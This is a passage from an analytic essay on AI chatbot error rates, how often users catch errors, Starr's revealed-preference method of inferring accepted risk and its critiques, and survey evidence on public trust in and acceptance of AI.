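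The newest results are from October 2026, when the Dewey Square Group, working for a nonprofit, tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to make a mistake such as missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of the testing bypassed the ordinary website, so some safeguards may have been off. The researchers replied that they had compared answers obtained with and without the website and found them similar.

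OpenAI has also measured errors in real conversations. In its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6% for the standard version of its successor, GPT-5, and 4.8% for the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI produced these figures itself and has since replaced the models.

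The better assistants seem to make a serious error in roughly 5% to 10% of answers to ordinary factual questions, allowing for differences in how errors are counted. Newer models may well do better. Weaker assistants do a good deal worse, as do most assistants on harder questions.

### Counting the errors that get through

The *catch rate* is the share of a system's errors that its users notice and correct. The number of errors that get past them is

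uncaught errors = uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Headlines often include only the first two factors. The New York Times' *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* multiplied an error rate of about one in ten by Google's five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This figure counts errors produced, so it would be the same whether users caught all of them or none.

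The share of errors that users catch can matter as much as the error rate. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 10% are wrong. Its users are wary and catch 80 of the 100 errors, so 20 get through. The provider then releases a version that is wrong only 2% of the time. Users have come to expect correct answers, and they catch just one of the 20 errors in the next 1,000 answers, so 19 get through. The new version cuts errors by four-fifths and saves users a lot of checking time, but they are hardly any safer.

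With these numbers, the better version cannot do more harm than the old one, because it makes only 20 errors in total. A smaller improvement could do more harm than the old version, as the second row below shows, again with invented figures.

| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors in 1,000 answers | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 100 | 20 |
| 5% | 20% | 50 | 40 |
| 2% | 5% | 20 | 19 |
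| 0.5% | 0% | 5 | 5 |

Between the first row and the second, the error rate halves but the share of errors that users miss rises from 20% to 80%, so twice as many errors get through. The mathematician John D. Cook describes this as a valley between unreliable and highly reliable systems. He says satellite navigation began as a source of suggestions that no driver followed blindly. It became dangerous once it had improved enough that people trusted it when they shouldn't have, then less dangerous as it improved further. Similarly, people on a flood plain have flood insurance because their lenders require it, while the people most at risk live somewhere that could flood but hasn't yet.

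Cook offers examples but no measurements. Whether a particular system has such a valley depends on how fast its users stop checking, which experiments would have to measure. The valley also requires users who were catching errors to begin with. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, points out that an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable may have no idea what a good answer looks like. Stein treats this as the central danger, and it may be if the measure is the total number of uncaught errors. But if such users catch almost nothing, their catch rate can hardly fall, so every improvement in the system makes them proportionally safer. The valley is more of a worry for doctors and lawyers, who can check the system's answers but might stop doing so.

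### When checking pays

Priya, another invented character, asks a chatbot when the last bus home leaves. If the answer is wrong, she will have to pay £30 for a taxi. She could look at the bus company's timetable, which would take a couple of minutes that she values at £1. The timetable is confusing, so looking would expose a wrong answer only 80% of the time. Checking is worth her while if

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of checking

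where the catch rate is now the chance that her own check finds an error. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, checking saves her £2.40 on average (0.10 × 0.80 × £30) and she should do it. If it is wrong 2% of the time, checking saves her 48p and she shouldn't bother. The break-even point is an error rate of about 4.2%.

So when a chatbot improves, people can have good reason to check it less. Stein calls this "an efficient response to cognitive cost", since checking an answer can take longer than getting it. Checking less for this reason isn't overtrust. Priya overtrusts the chatbot if she believes it is wrong 2% of the time when the real figure is 10%, because she then saves £1 of effort but gives up £2.40. An observer who sees only that she didn't check cannot tell whether she had good reason not to or trusted the chatbot too much. This is a problem for the second premise of the defence,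 that people's behaviour shows they have judged the risk.

Users can produce the third row of the table even when they behave sensibly. Suppose that at an error rate of 2%, 15 out of 16 users reasonably stop checking, and the other continues, perhaps from habit. If that user catches 80% of the errors she meets, only 5% of all users' errors are caught.

Now suppose Priya has passed the time on to some friends, who would spend £40 on taxis between them if it were wrong. At an error rate of 2%, her check would save them 64p and her 48p on average. The total of £1.12 is more than the £1 the check costs, so checking is worthwhile for the group but still not for Priya alone. The same is true at any error rate between about 1.8% and 4.2%.

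A considerate person or a conscientious doctor would check anyway. But Omar's doctor saves ten minutes by not checking, and Omar is the one who suffers the broken hip. Making her liable for his fall would narrow the gap between her interests and his, because she would bear part of his loss. Without liability or a similar incentive, a user can know the exact error rate, weigh it correctly and still expose other people to a risk that isn't worth imposing.

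### Knowing when to check

In practice Priya doesn't know the error rate. She needs *calibration*, a match between how far she trusts the chatbot and how often it is right, and an average error rate is only a rough guide to that. In the EBU study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Someone who learns to trust a chatbot on easy questions will trust it too much on hard ones.

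Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If a mistake would cost £1,000, checking at an error rate of 2% saves £16 on average, which justifies spending £1 on the check. A parent who never checks bus times still has good reason to read the leaflet before giving a child medicine.

Providers can make answers easier or harder to check. The start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, on 4,326 searches for The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google changed the underlying model. But the share of correct answers that Oumi could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes", and the questions came from a standard test, not from users. Many people don't follow links anyway;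 only one in four ChatGPT users say they do, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

### Shared errors, disasters and alternatives

The formula for uncaught errors leaves out several things that affect whether a system should be in use, including the harm that checking can do. If the wary users in the first row of the table wrongly "correct" 2% of the 900 right answers, they add 18 errors to the 20 they missed.

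It also treats errors as random. A chatbot that advises a thousand doctors can make the same mistake with all of them, whereas doctors working without it would mostly make different mistakes. In the October test, Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. If it gave everyone there the same dates, the lost votes would all be in a single race. However, one correction can also fix a shared error for everybody.

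Shared errors make second opinions less useful. If two chatbots are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one time in 100. If they draw on the same outdated pages, both could be wrong nearly one time in ten. The three chatbots that named the wrong pope suggest that this happens. Forum AI likewise found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all made errors that exaggerated how unusual American childcare costs are. Asking the same chatbot again helps only with errors that come and go. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found some inconsistent answers. But several models also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and repeating the question may not expose such a mistake.

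Tests of ordinary size can also easily miss rare disasters. If an error occurs once in 10,000 answers, a test of 2,709 answers has about a 76% chance of missing it. Yet if that error costs £1 million, it adds £100 to the expected loss from every answer, whereas a 10% chance of needing a £30 taxi adds £3. An error that affected one in 10,000 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about their health each day would affect 4,000 people a day.

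The biggest omission from most studies of error rates is a comparison with what people would have done without the system. If a chatbot's 1,000 answers leave 20 uncaught errors, and the same people would have made 50 mistakes on their own, the chatbot has reduced mistakes by 30. The Decoder notes that Oumi's test, for example, did not look at whether ordinary search results would have served users better. Where researchers have compared chatbots with search, chatbots have done respectably. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned almost exactly as much as people who used internet search. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that, in a test with questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, chatbots passed on the falsehoods less often than search engines did, though the AI summaries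 above search results did worse.

### Checking that replaces trust

In mathematics, checking can be so good that trust in the provider hardly matters. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms and from results already proved. If Lean rejects a proof that an AI system has written in its formal language, the attempt wastes some computing time and the system can try again. A system whose attempts each have an independent 1% chance of success will need 100 attempts on average, but the proof that passes is as sound as one from a system that never fails. The catch rate is practically 100%, so practically no errors get through, however many the system makes.

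Mathematicians still have to trust the core of the checker, which is small enough for experts to inspect. They also have to read the AI system's formal statement of the theorem, because Lean can confirm that the proof establishes that statement but not that the statement means what they intended. Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof.

Boiten makes an exception for AI inside a larger system that reliably catches its errors, and this case fits it almost perfectly. Such a system is hard to reproduce elsewhere because it needs an exact standard for a right answer and an easy way to apply it. A program can reject a paracetamol dose that is too high for the child's stated weight, but it can't check whether the parent typed the weight correctly or picked up the stronger syrup. News has no formal test, so a person has to check claims such as who the pope is.

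## What accident records and usage figures reveal about accepted risk

The second premise of the defence is that people who use AI systems despite the errors have judged the benefits worth the risks. The engineer Chauncey Starr made the same kind of inference about cars, aeroplanes and power stations in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (*Science*, 1969). He tried to work out from accident statistics how much danger Americans put up with for a given benefit. Most of the problems that critics found in his method also apply to inferring what people think of AI's risks from how many use it.

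### Starr's method

Starr assumed that national accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns in deaths caused by technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept later. He believed society finds a balance between benefit and danger by trial, error and correction, so the records should show where that balance lies.

He estimated each activity's risk as deaths per hour of exposure and its benefit in dollars. For activities people choose, such as hunting or skiing, he measured the benefit by what the average participant spent on them. For those where people have little choice, such as using electric power, he estimated how much the activity added to the average person's income.

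Chauncey Starr found that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. He saw this pattern in miners' wages, which were higher where accidents were more common, and in a chart of voluntary and involuntary activities.

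Finally, people seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease, which was about one death per million hours of life, or a little under 1% a year. As car travel became safer, more Americans travelled by car, until nearly all of them did and the risk settled slightly below the risk from disease. Starr thought this level probably represented "a true societal judgment" of how much risk the benefit was worth.

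### Otway and Cohen's reanalysis

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data. They saw an obvious advantage in his approach, which uses real-world decisions instead of laboratory answers. But they were surprised by how neat his results were, given the method's limits, and their own results were much less neat.

Otway and Cohen began with Starr's comparison of miners' accident rates and wages. Starr had used the whole wage, although most of a wage pays for the work rather than the risk. They estimated basic pay in American coal mines in 1967 at about $2.00 an hour, subtracted it, and compared accident rates with the remainder. The relation became roughly a straight line.

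Two hypothetical mines show why. One pays $2.60 an hour and the other pays $3.20, which is 23% more. If risk rises with the cube of the wage, the second mine is 86% more dangerous. But the pay for bearing that risk, which is the amount above $2.00, doubles from 60 cents to $1.20, so the risk almost doubles when the pay for bearing it doubles.

Even the straight line relating wages to accident risk may be misleading. Large coal mines generally paid more than small ones but had fewer accidents, the opposite of what one would expect if wages mainly compensated for danger. Otway and Cohen also cite a 1971 analysis that added other kinds of mining and data from various states, and found no justification for inferring any relationship.

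They then had a computer fit curves to Starr's points for other activities. For voluntary activities, the best exponent was 1.8 instead of 3. Starr's line for involuntary activities had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily on the benefit axis. The other three points alone gave an exponent of about 6.

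| Data | Starr's exponent | Exponent after reanalysis | Accepted risk if benefit doubles (Starr) | Accepted risk if benefit doubles (reanalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' pay | 3 | about 1 | 8 times | about 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | 8 times | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | about 6 | 8 times | about 64 times |

This also undermines the factor of 1,000, which was the gap between two roughly parallel lines. The refitted curves have different slopes and cross each other. If the gap is 1,000 at one level of benefit, it shrinks to about 50 when the benefit doubles and closes when the benefit reaches about five times its original level. Otway and Cohen still thought that people accept more risk when they can control or avoid it, and doubted only that Starr's data could measure how much more.

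As for the disease yardstick, many factors besides safety could explain why more Americans traveled by car. Participation in car travel grew about sevenfold while disposable income after inflation grew about fourfold, so more people may have been able to afford cars.

The estimates of benefit were just as fragile. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a head, almost a quarter of income per person. He reasoned that national income rises with energy use and that electricity accounted for 35% of American energy use. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the electricity, gas and sanitary services industry produced $25 billion a year, which would be only about $100 a head even if all of it were electricity. They didn't claim that either figure was correct. But if accepted risk rises with the cube of benefit, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the accepted risk by a factor of 1,000,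 which is as large as the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

Otway and Cohen also had little confidence in their own curves. They had fitted the curves only to test Starr's cubic rule, and with so few data points, moving one can change the result a lot.

### Taking the past as the standard

Better data would have given a better description of the risks Americans accepted but would not have shown that those risks were acceptable. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues examined the inference from accepted to acceptable in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They used the term *bootstrapping* for methods that take the balance a society has reached in the past as the standard for new decisions.

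The case for bootstrapping is that long experience can be a better guide than an analyst's model, especially if people have had time to notice and correct harm. But past practice also reflects what people didn't know and what they had no power to change, and bootstrapping builds both into the standard. Fischhoff and colleagues also stressed that people choose between options that carry risks, rather than accepting a level of risk in isolation. They may tolerate a dangerous option only until somebody offers a safer one.

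For example, about five people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven in 1969, compared with about two in 1990. A regulator who took the 1969 rate as society's true judgement of acceptable risk would have had little reason to seek that improvement.

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, had already criticised Starr in a Washington Post column in January 1970. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station, and Lederberg thought Starr was using this figure as a target for nuclear plants. Lederberg objected that the two risks were quite different for the people who bore them. He could pay extra for safe wiring and well-kept appliances at home, but to avoid a nuclear accident, he wrote, "I am not sure where I could emigrate." He thought the cost of the household precautions gave some measure of what safety was worth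 to people.

In a 1970 letter, Starr replied that he had not tried to set or advocate social values and had called his analysis approximate and exploratory. He had discussed nuclear plants mainly to show that owners may need more safety to protect an expensive investment than the public would demand. This lends some support to the third premise, about providers' interests, in cases such as reactors, where an accident would destroy the provider's own property. The support does not extend to a chatbot that suggests a wrong drug dose, because the error does not damage the chatbot.

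Otway and Cohen complained that people often cited Starr's equations as if they were laws of human behaviour, without the qualifications he had attached to them.

### How many people use AI, and what it is worth to them

In early December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story, reported that, according to OpenAI, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million pay for it. In February, OpenAI had reported 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. If the December count of paying users also includes both individuals and businesses, the number who pay has grown about twice as fast as the number who use it.

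People also use ChatGPT for much of what they once did with a search engine. OpenAI says ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, but the company has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, less than four years after it released ChatGPT, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Starr's process of trial, error and correction has therefore had little time to work, particularly on harms that are rare or slow to appear.

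The benefit of AI would be as hard to value for Starr's chart as the benefit of electricity was. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities by what people spent on them. By that measure, the benefit would be zero for the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT free, and £20 a month for an accountant with a £20 subscription. But if ChatGPT saves her 20 hours a month and her time is worth £30 an hour, she gains £600 a month. That is 30 times what she spends, so under Starr's cubic rule she should accept 27,000 times as much risk.

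Measuring the risk is even harder. Starr could use death records, but if a chatbot's bad advice causes a fall, the hospital records the fall and not the advice. It is also unclear which uses to group together. Lederberg, in *Note on Starr's analysis*, asked whether an analyst should put all knives in one category or sort them by length and sharpness. The count of ChatGPT users has the same problem, because it includes people who want a birthday poem and people who want a drug dose. If most users mainly want something like the poem, we can infer little from the total about how many would accept the risk of a wrong dose.

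### Employers and default settings

Some people use AI because their employer expects it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that "reflexive AI usage" was now a baseline expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. An employee may think a system wastes her time and still open it every day to avoid a bad review. Her use is evidence of what her employer thinks of the system. Employers have reasons to avoid costly mistakes, but they may know less than she does about how often the system gets her work wrong.

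This objection has limited force against the ChatGPT figures. OpenAI reported roughly 59 million paying users in February, of whom about 50 million were individual subscribers. Most of these subscribers presumably chose and paid for the product themselves.

Defaults are a bigger problem for other products' usage totals. Google shows AI Overviews whether or not the searcher asked for one, and in July 2025 it reported more than two billion monthly users. Someone who scrolls past the summary to reach a bus timetable has not shown that she thinks it is worth the risk of an error, and someone who reads it may be doing so only because scrolling past it is a nuisance.

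Even customers who pay for an AI product may not have chosen it. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over how it had added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its Microsoft 365 office software. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. A cheaper plan without Copilot existed, but customers could find it only by starting to cancel. Microsoft later apologised and offered refunds to customers who switched. The number of customers who had been paying for Copilot is a poor measure of how many wanted it, and the share who keep it after seeing both plans would be a much better one.

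Companies could quite easily test whether customers want an AI feature. They could switch it off for a random group, leave a visible button to turn it back on, and count how many people press it. The test would not show whether those people understood the feature's errors.

### Choosing without the error rate

People who choose freely can act only on the risk they believe they face. Roughly speaking, someone will use a chatbot's answer without checking it if

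benefit > believed chance of a harmful error × loss

Suppose Ruth, the patient with weak kidneys who asks a chatbot about her gabapentin, saves herself £10 worth of trouble by not ringing a pharmacist, and a bad fall would be as serious to her as losing £50,000. If she is weighing the risk at all, her use of the answer implies she puts the chance of a harmful error below 1 in 5,000. If the true chance is 1 in 500, she takes on an expected harm equivalent to losing £100 to save £10. Her use of the answer doesn't show which odds she had in mind.

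Otway and Cohen made the same objection to Starr's data, that accident records show how dangerous an activity was but not how dangerous people thought it was when they took it up. Lederberg likewise listed information and rational perception of the risk among the remaining problems in his note.

Experience corrects some mistaken beliefs about risk. *Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990) notes that workers can learn something about common injuries by watching colleagues, because about 3 in 100 workers a year miss a day of work because of an injury. Rare risks are much harder to learn about. If Ruth asked one dosing question a month and 1 in 500 answers was harmful, it would take her more than 40 years on average to get a harmful one. Zeckhauser and Viscusi add that if a process changes before people have enough experience with it, society may never learn how risky it is. This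 is likely with chatbots, which change every few months.

Even people who know the exact odds can weigh them badly. Zeckhauser and Viscusi describe a forced game of Russian roulette in which the player may pay to remove one bullet from a six-chamber gun. Removing a bullet cuts the chance of death by one in six, whether the gun holds three bullets or one. The player should pay at least as much when there are three, because one of the other two may kill her anyway, leaving her no use for the money. In experiments, people typically offer more to remove the only bullet, because that makes survival certain.

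These mistakes can also put people off systems that would help them. Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue that people tend to overestimate small risks, and that society gives too much weight to hard-to-estimate risks from new technologies. A parent who has read about one terrible piece of chatbot advice may avoid chatbots and guess a dose instead, even if guessing is worse. Her refusal is no better than Ruth's use as a guide to whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

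Growth in the number of users alone cannot show that people noticed AI models becoming more reliable. OpenAI's own tests found fewer factual errors in its newer models, and the number of users rose over the same period, but Starr's curve for car travel had the same shape. The models also gained new abilities, and more people heard about them from friends. Continued growth after bad publicity doesn't show that users weighed the errors and accepted them either, since many may never have seen the reports.

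### When somebody else bears the loss

When Omar's doctor passes on a chatbot's answer about a dose without checking it, usage figures count the doctor but not Omar, who takes the dose. The figures don't measure whether he would have objected, and he can't lower them by giving up a system he doesn't know about.

Starr's own results are evidence against using such a count to justify Omar's risk. If doctors accept a 1 in 5,000 chance of a harmful error in their own care, Starr's factor of 1,000 would put the level for patients with no say at 1 in 5 million. Otway and Cohen's reanalysis makes that number unreliable. But if people do accept more risk when they can avoid or control it, as Otway and Cohen also thought, users' choices will overstate what third parties would accept.

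Lederberg wanted the sponsors of untried technologies, and those who profit from them, to bear the burden of their risk. He thought a fair market needed this wherever information about a product costs a lot compared with the product itself. A free chatbot fits that condition well, because checking one of its answers about a drug can easily cost more than getting the answer. If providers had to pay for the harm, their decision to keep offering dosing advice would be better evidence that its benefits exceeded its risks, because they would lose money from the harm as well as earn it from the service.

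Usage figures also leave out people who suffer because nobody has deployed a system that would have helped them. Zeckhauser and Viscusi observe that the US Food and Drug Administration worries more about approving harmful drugs than about failing to approve good ones, partly because the harm from a bad drug is easier to see. A hospital that refuses an AI system can make the same mistake, and the patients it might have helped, like Omar, do not appear in the figures.

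### Where use is good evidence

The usage figures are still some evidence that people value ChatGPT. More than a billion people choose to open it every week, although search engines are also free. More than 100 million people pay for it or have employers who do. Subscribers who renew each month with their own money presumably think the service is worth the price, even if they don't know how often it is wrong.

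A user's judgement is especially good evidence when she can see the result and would bear the loss herself. People who ask for a spreadsheet formula or a recipe soon find out whether it works, and most would stop asking if the results were usually bad. The second premise is therefore probably true for much ordinary use. Banning chatbots altogether would take away something that very many people have good reason to value, so a regulator worried about drug doses should write rules for that use alone.

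## What surveys say people accept and whom they trust

Surveys can ask people what they think of a risk, which usage figures cannot show. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, Stephen Read and Barbara Combs tried this as an alternative to Starr's method, asking about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and some of the members' husbands.

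One group scored each activity's benefit to society, and another scored the risk of dying from it. Each group gave its lowest-rated activity a 10, and an activity twice as beneficial or risky as that one a 20. Both groups then said whether each activity's present risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve.

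Only 40% of answers were "acceptable". Half were that the activity should be safer, and the other 10% that it could be riskier. If society had already found the right balance by trial and error, as Starr believed, most answers should have been "acceptable". People were evidently living with many risks they thought too high, so putting up with a risk did not show that they had judged it worthwhile. Starr was partly right about benefits, though. Participants tended to call more risk acceptable when they thought an activity was more beneficial, but the link was fairly weak (correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups).

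In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The participants ranked the risks and benefits in much the same order as the League members had. But they called the present risk acceptable in 66% of their answers and too high in only 26%. Many of the activities had become safer since 1978, and the League members may also have had stricter standards, so it is hard to say how much opinion changed.

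The link between benefit and acceptable risk also disappeared in the replication. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, but on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk. They gave motor vehicles a 50, and those who had scored risks wanted driving to be nearly eight times safer. The replication therefore doesn't support the second premise of the defence, which assumes that people weigh risks against benefits, though two small samples can't settle whether they do.

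Both studies also asked about nine qualities of each risk, such as how new it was and whether people chose it. Two factors explained most of the variation in the answers. *Dread* is high for risks that seem catastrophic, fatal or beyond people's control. *Uncertainty* is high for risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood. Dread helps explain why participants in the replication rated nuclear power riskier than motor vehicles, which kill far more people. Dread had more influence in 2013 than in 1978, and it depended more on whether people could choose and control the risk.

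Neither list included AI. A chatbot's mistake about a drug dose would probably score high on uncertainty but low on dread, since it harms one person at a time and the user chose to ask. Omar didn't choose or control the risk his doctor took with his gabapentin, so people might well judge his case more harshly than Ruth's, even if the odds were the same.

### Trust in the output

Whether people trust AI output, whether they trust the companies behind it, and whether they accept its use are separate questions, though commentators often merge them. Someone might find a chatbot's answers useful but distrust the company that makes it, or approve of a hospital using an AI system that they would never consult on their own.

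For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 American adults between 19 and 23 March and asked "how much of the time" they thought they could trust "the information generated by AI". 3% said almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. Yet 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about. Since only 21% trusted it at least most of the time, at least 30% of adults had used it for research without trusting it that much.

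The public appears more trusting when the question is worded differently. From 7 to 9 November 2025, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 American adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Five per cent said a lot, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% not at all. Half therefore had at least some trust, compared with Quinnipiac's 21%. Most of this difference probably comes from the answer options, because someone who trusts AI "only some of the time" could easily tell NORC that they have "some" trust.

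NORC also found that trust depends heavily on use. At least some trust was the answer of 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of those who never used it. Weighting these groups by size gives about 68% among users as a whole. Part of the gap between use and trust therefore comes from counting the distrust of people who don't use AI. (The poll cannot show whether using AI makes people trust it or whether trusting people are more likely to use it.)

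Stated trust does not seem to follow reliability closely. Quinnipiac had asked the same question in April 2025, when 22% trusted AI most or almost all of the time. Over the next eleven months, the share who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% and the models improved a great deal, but trust stayed where it was. People may have noticed fewer errors but heard more about them, or they may have been giving their general opinion of AI.

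### Trust in the companies

The polls are less favourable to the third premise, which requires people to trust providers. In the trend tables published with Quinnipiac University's March poll (2026), 5% of adults said that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Another 47% said they did not, up from 37% a year earlier, and 46% said they did not know enough to say.

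This question does not quite measure the kind of trust the premise requires. A patient may doubt that a drug company represents her interests and still trust it to put the right dose in each tablet, because she knows that inspectors visit the factory and that a mistake would ruin the company. People could think of OpenAI or Google in the same way. But the answers do bear on commitment, which is part of trustworthiness, and hardly anyone credited the companies with it. The 46% who didn't know enough are also a problem for the premise that people who cannot judge a system rely on what they know of its provider.

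Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reported that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, who in most surveys know the most about AI, the share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Most businesses that use AI are deployers rather than providers, so the result is better evidence of trust in a bank that puts a chatbot on its website than in the company that built the chatbot. It offers little support for the argument for either.

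Survey results are more mixed outside the United States. The largest international study is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with partial funding from the accountancy firm KPMG. They found that people in emerging economies had high confidence in big technology companies, while people in advanced economies had less. In most places, people had more confidence in universities and healthcare institutions.

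### Acceptance of deployment

When Gillespie and colleagues asked "To what extent do you accept/approve the use of AI", 33% gave one of the two highest answers, 39% said moderately and 28% said slightly or not at all. The headline figure of 72% acceptance combines the first two groups. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, so at least a quarter of respondents counted as accepting AI without being willing to trust it.

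They also came close to asking about the second premise directly. When respondents compared the benefits of AI with the risks, 42% thought the benefits were greater, 32% the risks, and 26% thought they were balanced. But the question began "For you personally", so a doctor could truthfully answer that the benefits to her outweigh the risks to her, even though the risks of what she does with the system fall on Omar.

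The answers varied a lot between countries, as these results from Gillespie and colleagues show.

| Share of respondents who | All 47 countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least every few months | 66% | 58% | 80% |
| Are willing to trust AI | 46% | 39% | 57% |
| Accept its use at least moderately | 72% | 65% | 84% |
| Think its benefits outweigh its risks | 42% | 38% | 50% |
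| Think laws and safeguards are adequate | 43% | 37% | 55% |

The extremes are further apart, with 79% willing to trust AI in Nigeria and 25% in Finland. One possible reason is that AI has more to offer where doctors and other professionals are scarce. A Nigerian who compares a chatbot with no medical advice could reasonably accept more errors than a Finn who compares it with a clinic. The real difference may also be smaller, because an online survey misses people without internet access, and Nigeria has many more of them.

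People in different countries also seem to support different parts of the argument. In Japan, 41% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, about the average for all countries, but only 28% were willing to trust it. Many Japanese respondents apparently found AI worthwhile without trusting it, which fits the second premise much better than the third.

People's answers also depended on what the AI was for. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Respondents were most willing to trust AI in healthcare, at 52%, compared with 44% for generative AI and 42% for hiring and promotion. The survey described healthcare AI as informing decisions about diagnosis and treatment, so respondents were probably thinking of a tool a doctor would use. The researchers suggest that trust in medical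 professionals partly explains the result. If so, these respondents were trusting the deployer to check the system, and their answers would not support deploying a chatbot that tells patients directly what dose to take.

Quinnipiac asked people whether they would want a human, an AI tool or both to read medical scans if the AI were proven more accurate than a human. Even then, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill took this as a sign of low trust in AI. It could equally be good sense, because a human and a machine may make different mistakes and catch some of each other's. Either way, most people accepted the AI on the condition that a human also read the scans.

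The most recent American poll, conducted between 24 and 28 September, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported the results for AP-NORC, a polling centre that NORC runs with the Associated Press. AI was developing too fast according to 64% of respondents, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. This is evidence against the idea that people who use today's systems have approved of whatever companies release next. It doesn't show opposition to any system now in use, because someone can think AI is developing too fast and still be happy with the chatbot on her phone.

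People also want someone other than the companies to control AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% thought AI needed regulation. Much of the public in advanced economies does not yet tolerate AI by the Health and Safety Executive's standard, which requires confidence that someone is controlling the risk properly. However, 83% of respondents across the 47 countries knew of no AI law or policy in their own country. Some of those who called the safeguards inadequate, and some of those who were satisfied, may have been judging rules they had never heard of.

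### Conditions for legal AI

General survey questions give people little room to say what would make a use of AI acceptable. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues gave 488 Germans a specific scenario in June 2025. In it, a tenant and a landlord each consult an AI tool about their rights, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents listed the risks and benefits they saw, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

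The average was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation, both slightly above the midpoint. The European Union's AI Act puts mediation, but not legal advice, in its high-risk category. The average respondent apparently saw little difference between the two, perhaps because a dispute over rent seemed fairly minor in both cases.

People's explanations are more useful than their scores. They mentioned errors more than any other risk, and many also said AI lacks a human element, such as a judge's empathy or experience. The benefits they mentioned included help with paperwork, saved time and lower costs, including for people who can't afford a lawyer. Some rejected AI in legal disputes outright. Others would accept it if a person checked its output, lawyers backed it, a judge made the final decision, or it handled only simple cases under clear rules.

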